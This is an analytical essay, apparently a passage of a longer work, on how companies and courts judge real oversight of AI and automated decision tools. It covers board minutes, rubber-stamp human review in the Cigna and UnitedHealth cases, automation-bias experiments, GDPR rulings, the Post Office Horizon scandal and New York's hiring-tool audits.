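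Until 2025 the section did not define "books and records", and courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when the formal documents were inadequate. Amendments that Delaware adopted in March 2025 limit the term to a list that includes the company's charter and bylaws, the minutes of board and committee meetings, material given to the board or a committee in connection with its actions, recent annual financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce their functional equivalent. The shareholder must describe her purpose and the records she wants with reasonable particularity. To get anything else, she generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential to her purpose.

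Suppose one of the insurer's handlers emails a manager that nobody opens the claim files any more. Before the amendments, a shareholder had some chance of seeing that email. Now she probably won't see it unless somebody included it in the board papers. This makes the auditor's comparison harder for her, because she has lost access to the documents most likely to distinguish real oversight from nominal oversight.

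The company also has more reason to keep good minutes. A shareholder may be able to get other records if minutes are missing, but good minutes may be most of what the shareholder ever sees. Meredith Ervine notes in *Duty of Oversight* (2026) that good board documents may even persuade the shareholder's lawyers not to sue. The company can also insist that everything it hands over be treated as part of any later complaint, so that a judge can check a damaging quotation against the other documents.

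*Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) gives two examples of board minutes about AI. In the weak example, the chief technology officer updates the board, which takes no action. In the strong one, directors ask about a backlog in checking the underwriting model, request written answers within 30 days and schedule a follow-up for November. The three lawyers think the weak minutes offer no protection against an oversight claim, while the strong ones reflect the kind of engagement that satisfies both parts of Delaware's test.

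They are probably too hard on the weak minute, which at least shows that a report reached the board, and directors start with a presumption of good faith. They may be too generous to the strong minute, which shows only that the directors asked questions. The strong minute is easier to check, because someone can later look for the written answers and see whether the backlog shrank. But a company secretary who knows what judges look for could write the same minute after a two-minute discussion. If many did, such minutes would become weaker evidence of oversight but would still help in court.

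The incentive may still do some good, because directors who want the minutes to show a question have to ask one, and they may learn something unexpected from the answer. The amendments also restrict only what shareholders can inspect under section 220. A shareholder whose lawsuit survives dismissal can seek documents through discovery, and prosecutors and regulators have their own powers to obtain them.

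### How prosecutors look for a paper programme

American prosecutors consider whether a company's controls worked when they decide whether to charge it and what penalty to seek. The U.S. Department of Justice Criminal Division's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (updated September 2024) tells them to ask whether a compliance programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. It also tells them to find out whether the programme is a "paper program".

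Many of the questions in the guide, which is not a checklist, are about events that would be unlikely under a compliance programme that existed only on paper. Prosecutors may ask whether the company has stopped or changed any deals because its compliance staff raised concerns, and whether it has refused those staff money or more people, and why. They may also ask whether it tests its hotline by following a report from start to finish, and whether managers have lost pay over misconduct they should have prevented.

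The questions on AI similarly cover whether controls keep a system to its intended purposes, what standard of human decision-making the company compares it with, and how quickly the company can detect and correct decisions that conflict with its values. The insurer's file would do badly here because its register gives the tool's purpose as summarising, but the company has no control to check whether handlers use it that way.

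Under the guide, misconduct does not by itself show that a programme was ineffective, and detecting misconduct is a strong sign that the programme was working. A record of problems found is therefore more valuable to a company than a record with no problems, though a manager preparing for an audit might expect the opposite.

These criteria don't cover what a board owes when nobody suspects a crime. They remain relevant to companies because the department still expects effective, risk-based compliance programmes under its March 2026 enforcement policy, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. That policy applies only to companies, as A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* points out, so a company that earns leniency under it does not protect its directors or staff.

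### Fault, liability and explanation

The same file can help a director, do little for her company and leave a customer with no explanation.

Whether a director was at fault depends largely on what she knew and did, so minutes showing that the board asked sensible questions about the summariser would be good evidence in her favour, and in Delaware they would probably be enough to clear her.

The company's liability depends on the claim against it. The insurer must pay valid claims whatever its minutes show, although a regulator might reduce a fine because of them. Boeing's board papers likewise did not stop the FAA from capping production of the 737 MAX after the accident. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement it made after the earlier crashes, and in 2025 Boeing agreed to pay the victims' families and beneficiaries another $444.5 million.

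The duty to explain can remain after both questions are answered, and a large file may not be enough to meet it. A federal judge who rejected a proposed plea agreement between Boeing and the Justice Department noted that, after three years of government monitoring, it was still "not clear what all Boeing has done to breach" its earlier agreement.

To explain to the customer why the insurer refused her claim, someone would need to know what the tool recommended, which version produced the recommendation, what the handler read and why the handler agreed. The board's minutes would not contain this information. The handler's entry on the claim could have recorded it, but it contains only her name and the time she clicked.

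## When a human signature no longer means a human decision

A handler's name on a refused claim shows that she closed it, but whether she made the decision depends on the conditions she worked under. California's privacy regulations, described earlier, cover competence, information and the authority to change the result. A handler also needs enough time and the freedom to disagree with the tool. Even a competent handler with full authority can't review a claim in four seconds, and she won't keep disagreeing if her manager marks her down for it.

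At the insurer, any of the five could be missing without the sign-off disappearing:

| Condition | How it could be missing | What the record would still contain |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Each handler has to close 300 claims a day, or one every 90 seconds | 300 sign-offs |
| Information | The screen shows only the summary, and the file is in another system | The same sign-off as from a handler who read the file |
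| Competence | Temporary staff learn the software but not how to read a policy | A sign-off and a training certificate |
| Authority | Only a supervisor, who is rarely available, can overturn a refusal | A sign-off from the person named as the reviewer |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Handlers who often overrule the tool lose their bonus | A sign-off and a low rate of disagreement |

The last case is the most misleading, because the penalty makes the record look better. An auditor who sees that handlers overrule the tool once in 500 claims may conclude that the tool is accurate. Evidence of the missing conditions exists in staffing plans, login data and bonus schemes, but companies seldom keep these with the AI system's approval file.

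### Cigna and UnitedHealth

In Board Agenda, the Kakabadses accept that documentation proves a decision took place, even if it doesn't prove that anyone understood it. Lawsuits against two American health insurers cast doubt on whether documentation proves even that a decision took place.

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of its medical directors, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the denial letter. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that, according to Cigna's internal records, this director had refused roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

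The refusals came from a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which is more than a decade old and much simpler than a language model. Cigna listed the tests and treatments it would accept for each illness, and software flagged any claim that did not match. According to former employees, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign fifty. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

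These reviewers were qualified doctors, but they lacked time and information, and Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. An outside doctor who did read van Terheyden's records, seven months after his test, found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients pursue a claim that far, and Cigna itself had estimated that only 5% would appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody is denied care because the reviews happen after treatment. A former executive who helped create the system defended it on the grounds that reviewing a small claim by hand can cost more than paying it. That is a fair argument for automating small claims, but not for putting a doctor's signature on the refusals.

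Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case continue but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, allowing the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A patient who receives a signed letter cannot easily tell which process produced it. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also gives a trial date of November 2027. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people,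 according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing her with similar past patients. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the government's health insurance for older Americans. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing care, and that staff had to follow the estimate or risk losing their jobs. The *Complaint* (2023) describes a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, which is less than five hours on a projected stay of 20 days. STAT, the news outlet that exposed the practice, called this an "overall" target in *Denied by AI*, its entry for the Online Journalism Awards. Staff could presumably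 let one patient stay longer if another left early, but a team whose patients generally needed more care than the tool projected would miss the target if it gave them that care.

The often-quoted 90% error rate for nH Predict is an allegation, and it counts only refusals that patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a critic's account of the case, reports the complaint's claim that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 200 of every 100,000 refused patients would appeal and about 180 would win. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all refusals may be far below 90%, though it could still be high enough to alarm a board.

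UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegation. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that only doctors refuse coverage, after individual review and without relying on nH Predict. Nurses and therapists who work as care coordinators can approve care but not refuse it. They use the tool to plan for a patient's discharge and to help decide when to check whether she still needs care, though the company says they set that schedule using their own clinical judgement.

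Even on this account, the tool may affect the result. A doctor cannot end a patient's coverage on day 16 unless someone refers the case that day. If the estimate leads a coordinator to schedule the check earlier, it influences when the doctor considers ending coverage, even if the doctor never sees the estimate. The court has not yet weighed the evidence on whether this happened often or harmed anyone.

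Most of the plaintiffs' claims failed because federal law overrides them. Their contract claims survived, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), because UnitedHealth told customers in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care. The company must therefore defend its statement that people decided. In March 2026 the court's *Order* (2026) required it to disclose documents on whether its designers meant nH Predict to supplant doctors, how it assessed and disciplined care coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board had done. These documents bear much more directly on the five conditions than signed refusals do. No court has decided whether nH Predict made the decisions. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December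 2026 to ask for class certification and schedules the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### What a low departure rate proves

Researchers have also tried to judge human review by counting how often people depart from a system's output. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three categories, using software that scored their answers in an interview. Clerks could change the category, which determined what help a person could get, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to *AI governance in the public sector* (2020) by Maciej Kuziemski and Gianluca Misuraca. In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and the estimate can affect parole decisions. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, reported in *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates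 are paroled* (2021) that staff disagreed with the system about 3% of the time.

The tools may have been accurate, which would also explain these figures. Two teams can have the same departure rate even if only one of them reads the files. Suppose the insurer's tool makes 10,000 recommendations, 300 of them wrong, and two teams of handlers each overrule it 300 times, a departure rate of 3%. The first team reads the files, corrects 240 of the 300 mistakes and wrongly overrules 60 good recommendations. The second team picks claims at random to look busy, so it corrects only about nine mistakes and wrongly overrules about 291 good recommendations.

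The insurer therefore needs to know how many of the tool's errors its handlers catch. It could have experienced staff decide a random sample of claims from the files, without seeing the tool's recommendations, and then compare their decisions with those recommendations and with what the original handlers did. Unlike the altered-recommendation test, this would also show how often the tool is wrong in normal use. Appeals are a poor substitute, as the UnitedHealth figures show. Login data can also help, because a handler who never opened a file cannot have checked the summary against it.

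In Poland, Kuziemski and Misuraca attributed the clerks' behaviour to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. Two of the five conditions were therefore weak, which makes rubber-stamping a more likely explanation than accuracy. The Catalan figure is harder to interpret. If staff keep a prisoner inside because of a high score, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended if released, so some of the tool's mistakes go undetected.

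### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence suggests it is wrong. Experiments can measure it more directly than departure rates can, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT. The other half saw ChatGPT advice that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the cases. The doctors with sound advice scored about 85% on average for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice about 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The study was small and used written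 cases, but the doctors were competent, had been warned about AI's weaknesses and were free to ignore the advice. A training certificate in the insurer's file would therefore be weak evidence that its handlers could resist a bad recommendation.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues found a larger effect in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people chose candidates for interview with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. They were not professional recruiters with reputations at stake, so the figure may overstate the effect in a real company. Still, an employer that relies on a human to remove the software's bias risks having that person approve and sign biased decisions.

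Reviewers can also accept an AI's mistakes because disagreeing takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions for labelling images. Those who had to correct any mistake they reported were more likely to accept wrong suggestions than those who only had to report it. Many companies unintentionally create a similar imbalance by requiring a written reason from anyone who overrules a tool but only a click from anyone who agrees. The written reasons are useful evidence, so the insurer should keep collecting them, but it could also ask for a short reason on a random sample of agreements.

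### Whether a right to overrule can do harm

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks results like these undermine the usual policy response to risky algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect. More seriously, he argues that the policies can do harm by making it acceptable for governments to use flawed systems. An agency that could not justify letting an algorithm decide alone can defend it as mere advice to an official. When the algorithm errs, its supplier and the agency's leaders can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

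Green was writing about governments, but the insurer's committee could make the same mistake. It might reject a tool that wrongly refuses 3% of valid claims, yet approve it if told that a handler will check every refusal. If the handlers catch one error in ten, the insurer still wrongly refuses 2.7% of valid claims.

There is good evidence that people sometimes catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software estimated the risk to each child. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overruling it needed a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the call and the county's records, so they did not depend on the score to learn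 about the family.

This counters the claim that human review cannot work, but is compatible with most of Green's proposals. He wants an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. Allegheny's staff could meet that test at least in part, unlike the doctors who signed Cigna's batches. A company should likewise assume that review removes no errors until it has measured how many its own staff remove at their normal working speed.

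### Courts that look past the signature

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company could try to avoid this restriction by having an employee sign each decision, or by buying a score and leaving the final step to someone else.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scores bought from an outside agency in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score, and it declined to reveal how it weighted the factors. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated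 decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that otherwise the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to.

The judgment does not ban credit scores, since Article 22 has exceptions for consent, contractual necessity and laws that contain safeguards. It also does not apply to a company that barely considers a score. But if the insurer's handlers nearly always follow the tool's recommendations, the tool's supplier might be making decisions under European law, even though the insurer's register describes the tool as a summariser.

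In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said a specialist team had examined the cases. The court was not persuaded that the team's role amounted to "much more than a purely symbolic act", partly because Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and had not spoken to the drivers first. In a related judgment the same day against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also treated automated fraud scores and pay deductions as falling within the rules on automated decisions.

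The court effectively made Uber prove the conditions of review instead of presuming them because Uber had a review team. That burden is reasonable, because drivers cannot see how long a reviewer in another country spent on their case. It is also much heavier than the burden directors face in Delaware, where a sincere attempt at oversight is usually enough.

### Naming one accountable person

A regulator might try to avoid these arguments by requiring every company to name someone who answers for each system. The best-known version in finance is Britain's Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to insurers since 2018. The regulators approve each senior manager in advance, and a written statement sets out what she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can act against her personally, but they must prove that she failed to take the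 steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

The regime has no separate role for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in its *AI Update* (2024) that a senior manager's existing responsibilities cover the use of AI in her part of the business. In September 2025 it said it did not plan extra rules for AI. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach as "wait and see" in January 2026, and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI they answer for.

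A case about ordinary software suggests what such guidance might contain. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for relying on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without doing enough to check them. A senior manager who accepts a supplier's word that its claims tool only summarises would take a similar risk.

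When a dozen people have each handled part of a system, a manager named as accountable for it cannot say that she thought someone else was watching it. She also has a personal reason to ask questions. But being named does not mean she understands the system. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of firms said they had an accountable person for their AI framework, while 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. The "reasonable steps" test may also lead managers to collect documents to prove they took steps, which repeats the problem of the clean file among more senior staff.

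Below the senior managers, a named person may have even less control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human nearest an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that this person can take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

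One of her examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber had employed a safety driver to watch the road and take over if necessary. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of its drivers, and people are known to be bad at monitoring a machine that almost never requires them to intervene. Her case shows that a person can be at fault and still take more of the blame than her degree of control justifies.

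The claims handler is in a similar position. She may have been careless in clicking "approve" without opening the file, but if her manager required her to close a claim every 90 seconds, she could not have read the files and kept her job. The Senior Managers regime can correct this if the regulator asks who set that target and whether the senior manager responsible knew about it. The insurer would make matters worse by responding with a second box for the handler to tick, confirming that she had read the file.

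## How procedures and practice come apart inside a company

The insurer could lose control of its claims and still keep its records in order, even if everyone told the truth and no handler ticked a box to say she had read a file she never opened. The project manager enters the summariser in the register under its correct name and supplier. A reviewer in the risk team confirms that the tool went through every approval step. The compliance team tells the board that the company approved 40 AI systems this year and that none is overdue for review. They could all make these true statements without looking at a claim.

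Sociologists, lawyers and economists have tried to explain how an organisation's practice comes to differ from its procedures. They disagree about how deliberate the gap is and how much harm it does, so their explanations imply different remedies.

### Structures that exist for outsiders

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them. A company with a safety department looks well run, which helps it attract customers and lenders whether or not the department makes anything safer. Because the expected structure may also get in the way of the work, organisations keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Staff work as they think best, managers avoid inspecting them closely, and everyone trusts the others to act in good faith. Schools, for example,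 carefully control who qualifies as a teacher but seldom check what happens in lessons.

Decoupling does little harm if the teachers are good and the forms are pointless. It is more dangerous at the insurer because the handlers no longer use the professional judgement that would make up for a weak procedure.

Meyer and Rowan's paper was theoretical, but later research found decoupling in large companies. James Westphal and Edward Zajac, in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), studied American firms that announced plans to buy back their own shares. Some firms never carried out their plans, and this was more likely where top executives had more power over the board. Decoupling may therefore serve managers' interests as well as protect the work.

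Michael Power, an accounting professor, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why auditors often miss differences between procedure and practice. An auditor cannot watch everything a large organisation does, so she checks its controls by asking whether a procedure exists and whether the right person signed. The organisation learns to produce this evidence. Power called such checks "rituals of verification", because they can reassure people without revealing much about what the organisation does. Checking controls is still sensible if the auditor also tests whether they catch mistakes.

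Power also described an opposite failure, colonisation, in which the work changes to suit the audit. If the insurer judges its handlers by how many reviews they complete, they may complete more reviews and read less of each file.

### Structures that courts accept

Companies have more reason to keep a weak procedure if a court will accept it as proof of compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happened in American employment law. The civil rights statutes banned discrimination but left largely unclear what employers had to do to comply, so personnel managers and lawyers created written policies and grievance procedures. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to these policies and procedures, often inferring that an employer had not discriminated merely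 because it had them.

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec put more weight on companies' incentives. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), she argued that many areas of US law reduce a company's liability if it has a compliance programme, despite little evidence that these programmes reduced misconduct. A company can therefore save money by buying the cheapest programme that will satisfy a court. The Justice Department guidance described earlier is partly an attempt to stop this.

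### When nobody can change the decision

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies described a different problem, the "accountability sink", an arrangement that separates the people a decision affects from anyone who could change it. An airline passenger whose flight is cancelled complains to a gate agent who has no power to help, and whoever wrote the policy never hears the complaint. In one of his examples, KLM staff at Amsterdam's airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder in 1999 because they had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a government instruction that none of them could change.

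The airline staff Davies describes follow the procedure exactly, while staff in the organisations Meyer and Rowan describe quietly work around it. Closer inspection would expose a school where nobody teaches, but it would have found the airline's staff complying perfectly. Those staff needed someone with the authority to make an exception. Edelman and Krawiec also disagree about motive. Edelman's managers may sincerely believe that their procedures are what the law requires, while Krawiec's companies have a financial reason not to find out whether they are.

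The insurer could have several of these problems at once. Its approval file has little to do with how handlers work, but the handlers follow the tool so closely that a customer who calls may find nobody able to overrule it.

### What registers, reviews and reports leave out

A register that lists AI systems by name and provider can be accurate and still omit the decisions they influence. It also misses any system that nobody reports. New York City's government relies on its agencies to declare the AI they use, and according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), it still had no complete inventory three years after state auditors first criticised its approach.

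Approval reviews have a similar limit. A reviewer can confirm that somebody tested the summariser and that the committee met without learning what handlers do with a summary when they are rushed. Board reports then summarise the reviews. GRC Report's *AI Authorization Is Not AI Accountability*, an opinion piece in a trade publication, describes board reports that give accuracy rates, deployment statistics and counts of exceptions but don't identify who answers for the decisions. It gives no data on how common this is. An accuracy rate measures the tool's output, but not what handlers do with its mistakes.

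*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, suggests that more procedures might even make things worse. It argues that as companies spread the supervision of AI across legal, compliance, risk, ethics and technology teams, each team gets some authority but none has enough to intervene. The preprint does not test this idea, and five teams may also catch mistakes that one would miss. The insurer's board could find out which is happening by asking who can switch the summariser off today and whose permission they would need.

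### The EU AI Act and the case for procedure

The EU's AI Act requires firms that supply or use AI systems it classes as high-risk to meet duties on risk assessment, documentation and human oversight. It does not regulate boards directly, but Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that the Act will still affect directors.

Montagnani and Passador start from the assumption behind the business judgment rule described earlier, that directors used their own judgement, even if badly. That assumption is weaker when a system the directors do not understand has in effect made the decision. The Act's procedures are supposed to keep people in control, but the two fear that directors will meet the requirements with checklists and audit trails and never question the system. Courts would then be protecting "not discretion, but abdication".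 Montagnani and Passador also complain that a tool that filters CVs by keyword may carry much the same duties as a fully autonomous hiring platform, so companies could put a lot of effort into documenting minor risks.

This warning is plausible, and Power's account explains how it could come true. But it is a legal argument, without evidence of how boards behave under the Act. The remedies Montagnani and Passador propose are also largely procedural: traceable records of the board's deliberations, a set process for reporting strange outputs, and notes of when directors disagreed with an algorithm. A board can produce all of these, like well-written minutes, without any real deliberation.

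Companies are right to keep records even when they may be inaccurate, because an outsider would find it very hard to contest a decision without them. Even a false record can help a customer whose claim was refused, because it commits the company to a statement that she can disprove. UnitedHealth's patients would have had less basis for a challenge if the company had not stated in its policy documents who makes the decisions.

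When a company's paperwork doesn't reflect its practice, it is therefore better to ask which records the company should keep than to require fewer. A British scandal shows how much the choice of records matters.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its British branches. Horizon is conventional software, not AI. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, were responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. If Horizon showed a shortfall that a subpostmaster did not recognise, she could not record a dispute in the software. She could ring a helpline, but she had to accept the figures to carry on trading, and the Post Office could later use those accounts as evidence against her. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it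 was not, which a subpostmaster without access to Fujitsu's data could rarely do.

*Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. The public inquiry, led by retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

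The Post Office had plenty of documents to reassure its leaders. In 2010 a manager named Rod Ismay wrote a paper giving reasons to trust Horizon. He warned against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court. In 2014 the accountancy firm Deloitte did what it called a "desktop review" of the system's controls, reading documents about them but not testing whether they worked. This was almost exactly the kind of check that Power had described.

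Documents that were more worrying did not always reach the board. In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, whose evidence had supported prosecutions, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Alice Perkins, then the board's chair, told the inquiry she had not seen this advice. Her successor, Tim Parker, received a lawyer's review in 2016 that recommended further investigation but, on the advice of the company's general counsel, did not share it with the other directors.

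The directors had some warning. In July 2013, the forensic accountants Second Sight reported two defects that had affected 76 branches. They also wrote that they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, and the Post Office emphasised that statement in public. A careful director could have asked how much of the system Second Sight had examined by then.

Williams published the first volume of his findings in July 2025, after hearing 298 witnesses. He was satisfied that "a number of senior, and not-so-senior" employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office had nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The volume dealt mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation, and left blame for a later report. The police are also investigating, and by May 2026 they had interviewed 13 of 53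 people of interest under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

Some of the people involved in Horizon may have lied, so it is a poor example of records going wrong while everybody is honest. But some of those who passed on reassurances could have been honest. A director who read that Horizon had good controls was reading a document based on other documents, and none of them included a comparison of the software's figures with the cash in a branch.

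When 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's internal logs of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. The logs helped persuade the High Court in 2019 that bugs in the Horizon accounting software could cause shortfalls. Engineers had kept these logs to help them fix the software, and the logs proved much more reliable than the papers written to reassure people.

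### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices on the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, so two could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described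 its hiring process. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no such tool, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law. The study calls this "null compliance".

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

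Missing information can make the ratio almost meaningless. Suppose another 50 people applied but did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 150 women and their true ratio was about 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio was 1.2. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Under the most pessimistic assumption for each group, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, the figure was still 28%.

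The audits also revealed little about how a particular employer used its tool. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers, so an audit could contain few or none of the decisions made by the company that published it. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of real applications. In one of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. The researchers could not tell which jobs the tool was for in 62% of the audits. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which removed the earlier results from view.

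In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, which is a poor result. According to city guidance described in National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer that publishes a poor result does not have to act on it. But other discrimination laws still apply, so rejected applicants may be able to use the result as evidence in a lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to decide that the audit law doesn't cover them.

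Enforcement did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reported on the DCWP's first two years of enforcing the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

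The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it received very few complaints, and the test calls suggest this was partly because complaints got lost. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why so few people complained or to look for violations proactively. Its approach may now be changing under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases.

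Under Local Law 144, employers published audits, auditors calculated ratios and the agency reviewed the results, but no one established whether applicants were treated fairly. The law still helped, because neither the researchers nor the Comptroller could have found these faults without the published audits.

### How an outsider can tell

An outsider can use the Comptroller's methods to check whether a company's records still describe its work. One method is to give a sample of the company's completed reviews to someone else and compare the results. If the insurer's risk team finds one problem in 32 reviews and an independent reviewer finds 17, the team is probably only checking that the forms are complete. Another is for a regulator to trace the complaints of ten customers who disputed a refusal and find out whether any reached a person who could change the decision, and how long that took.

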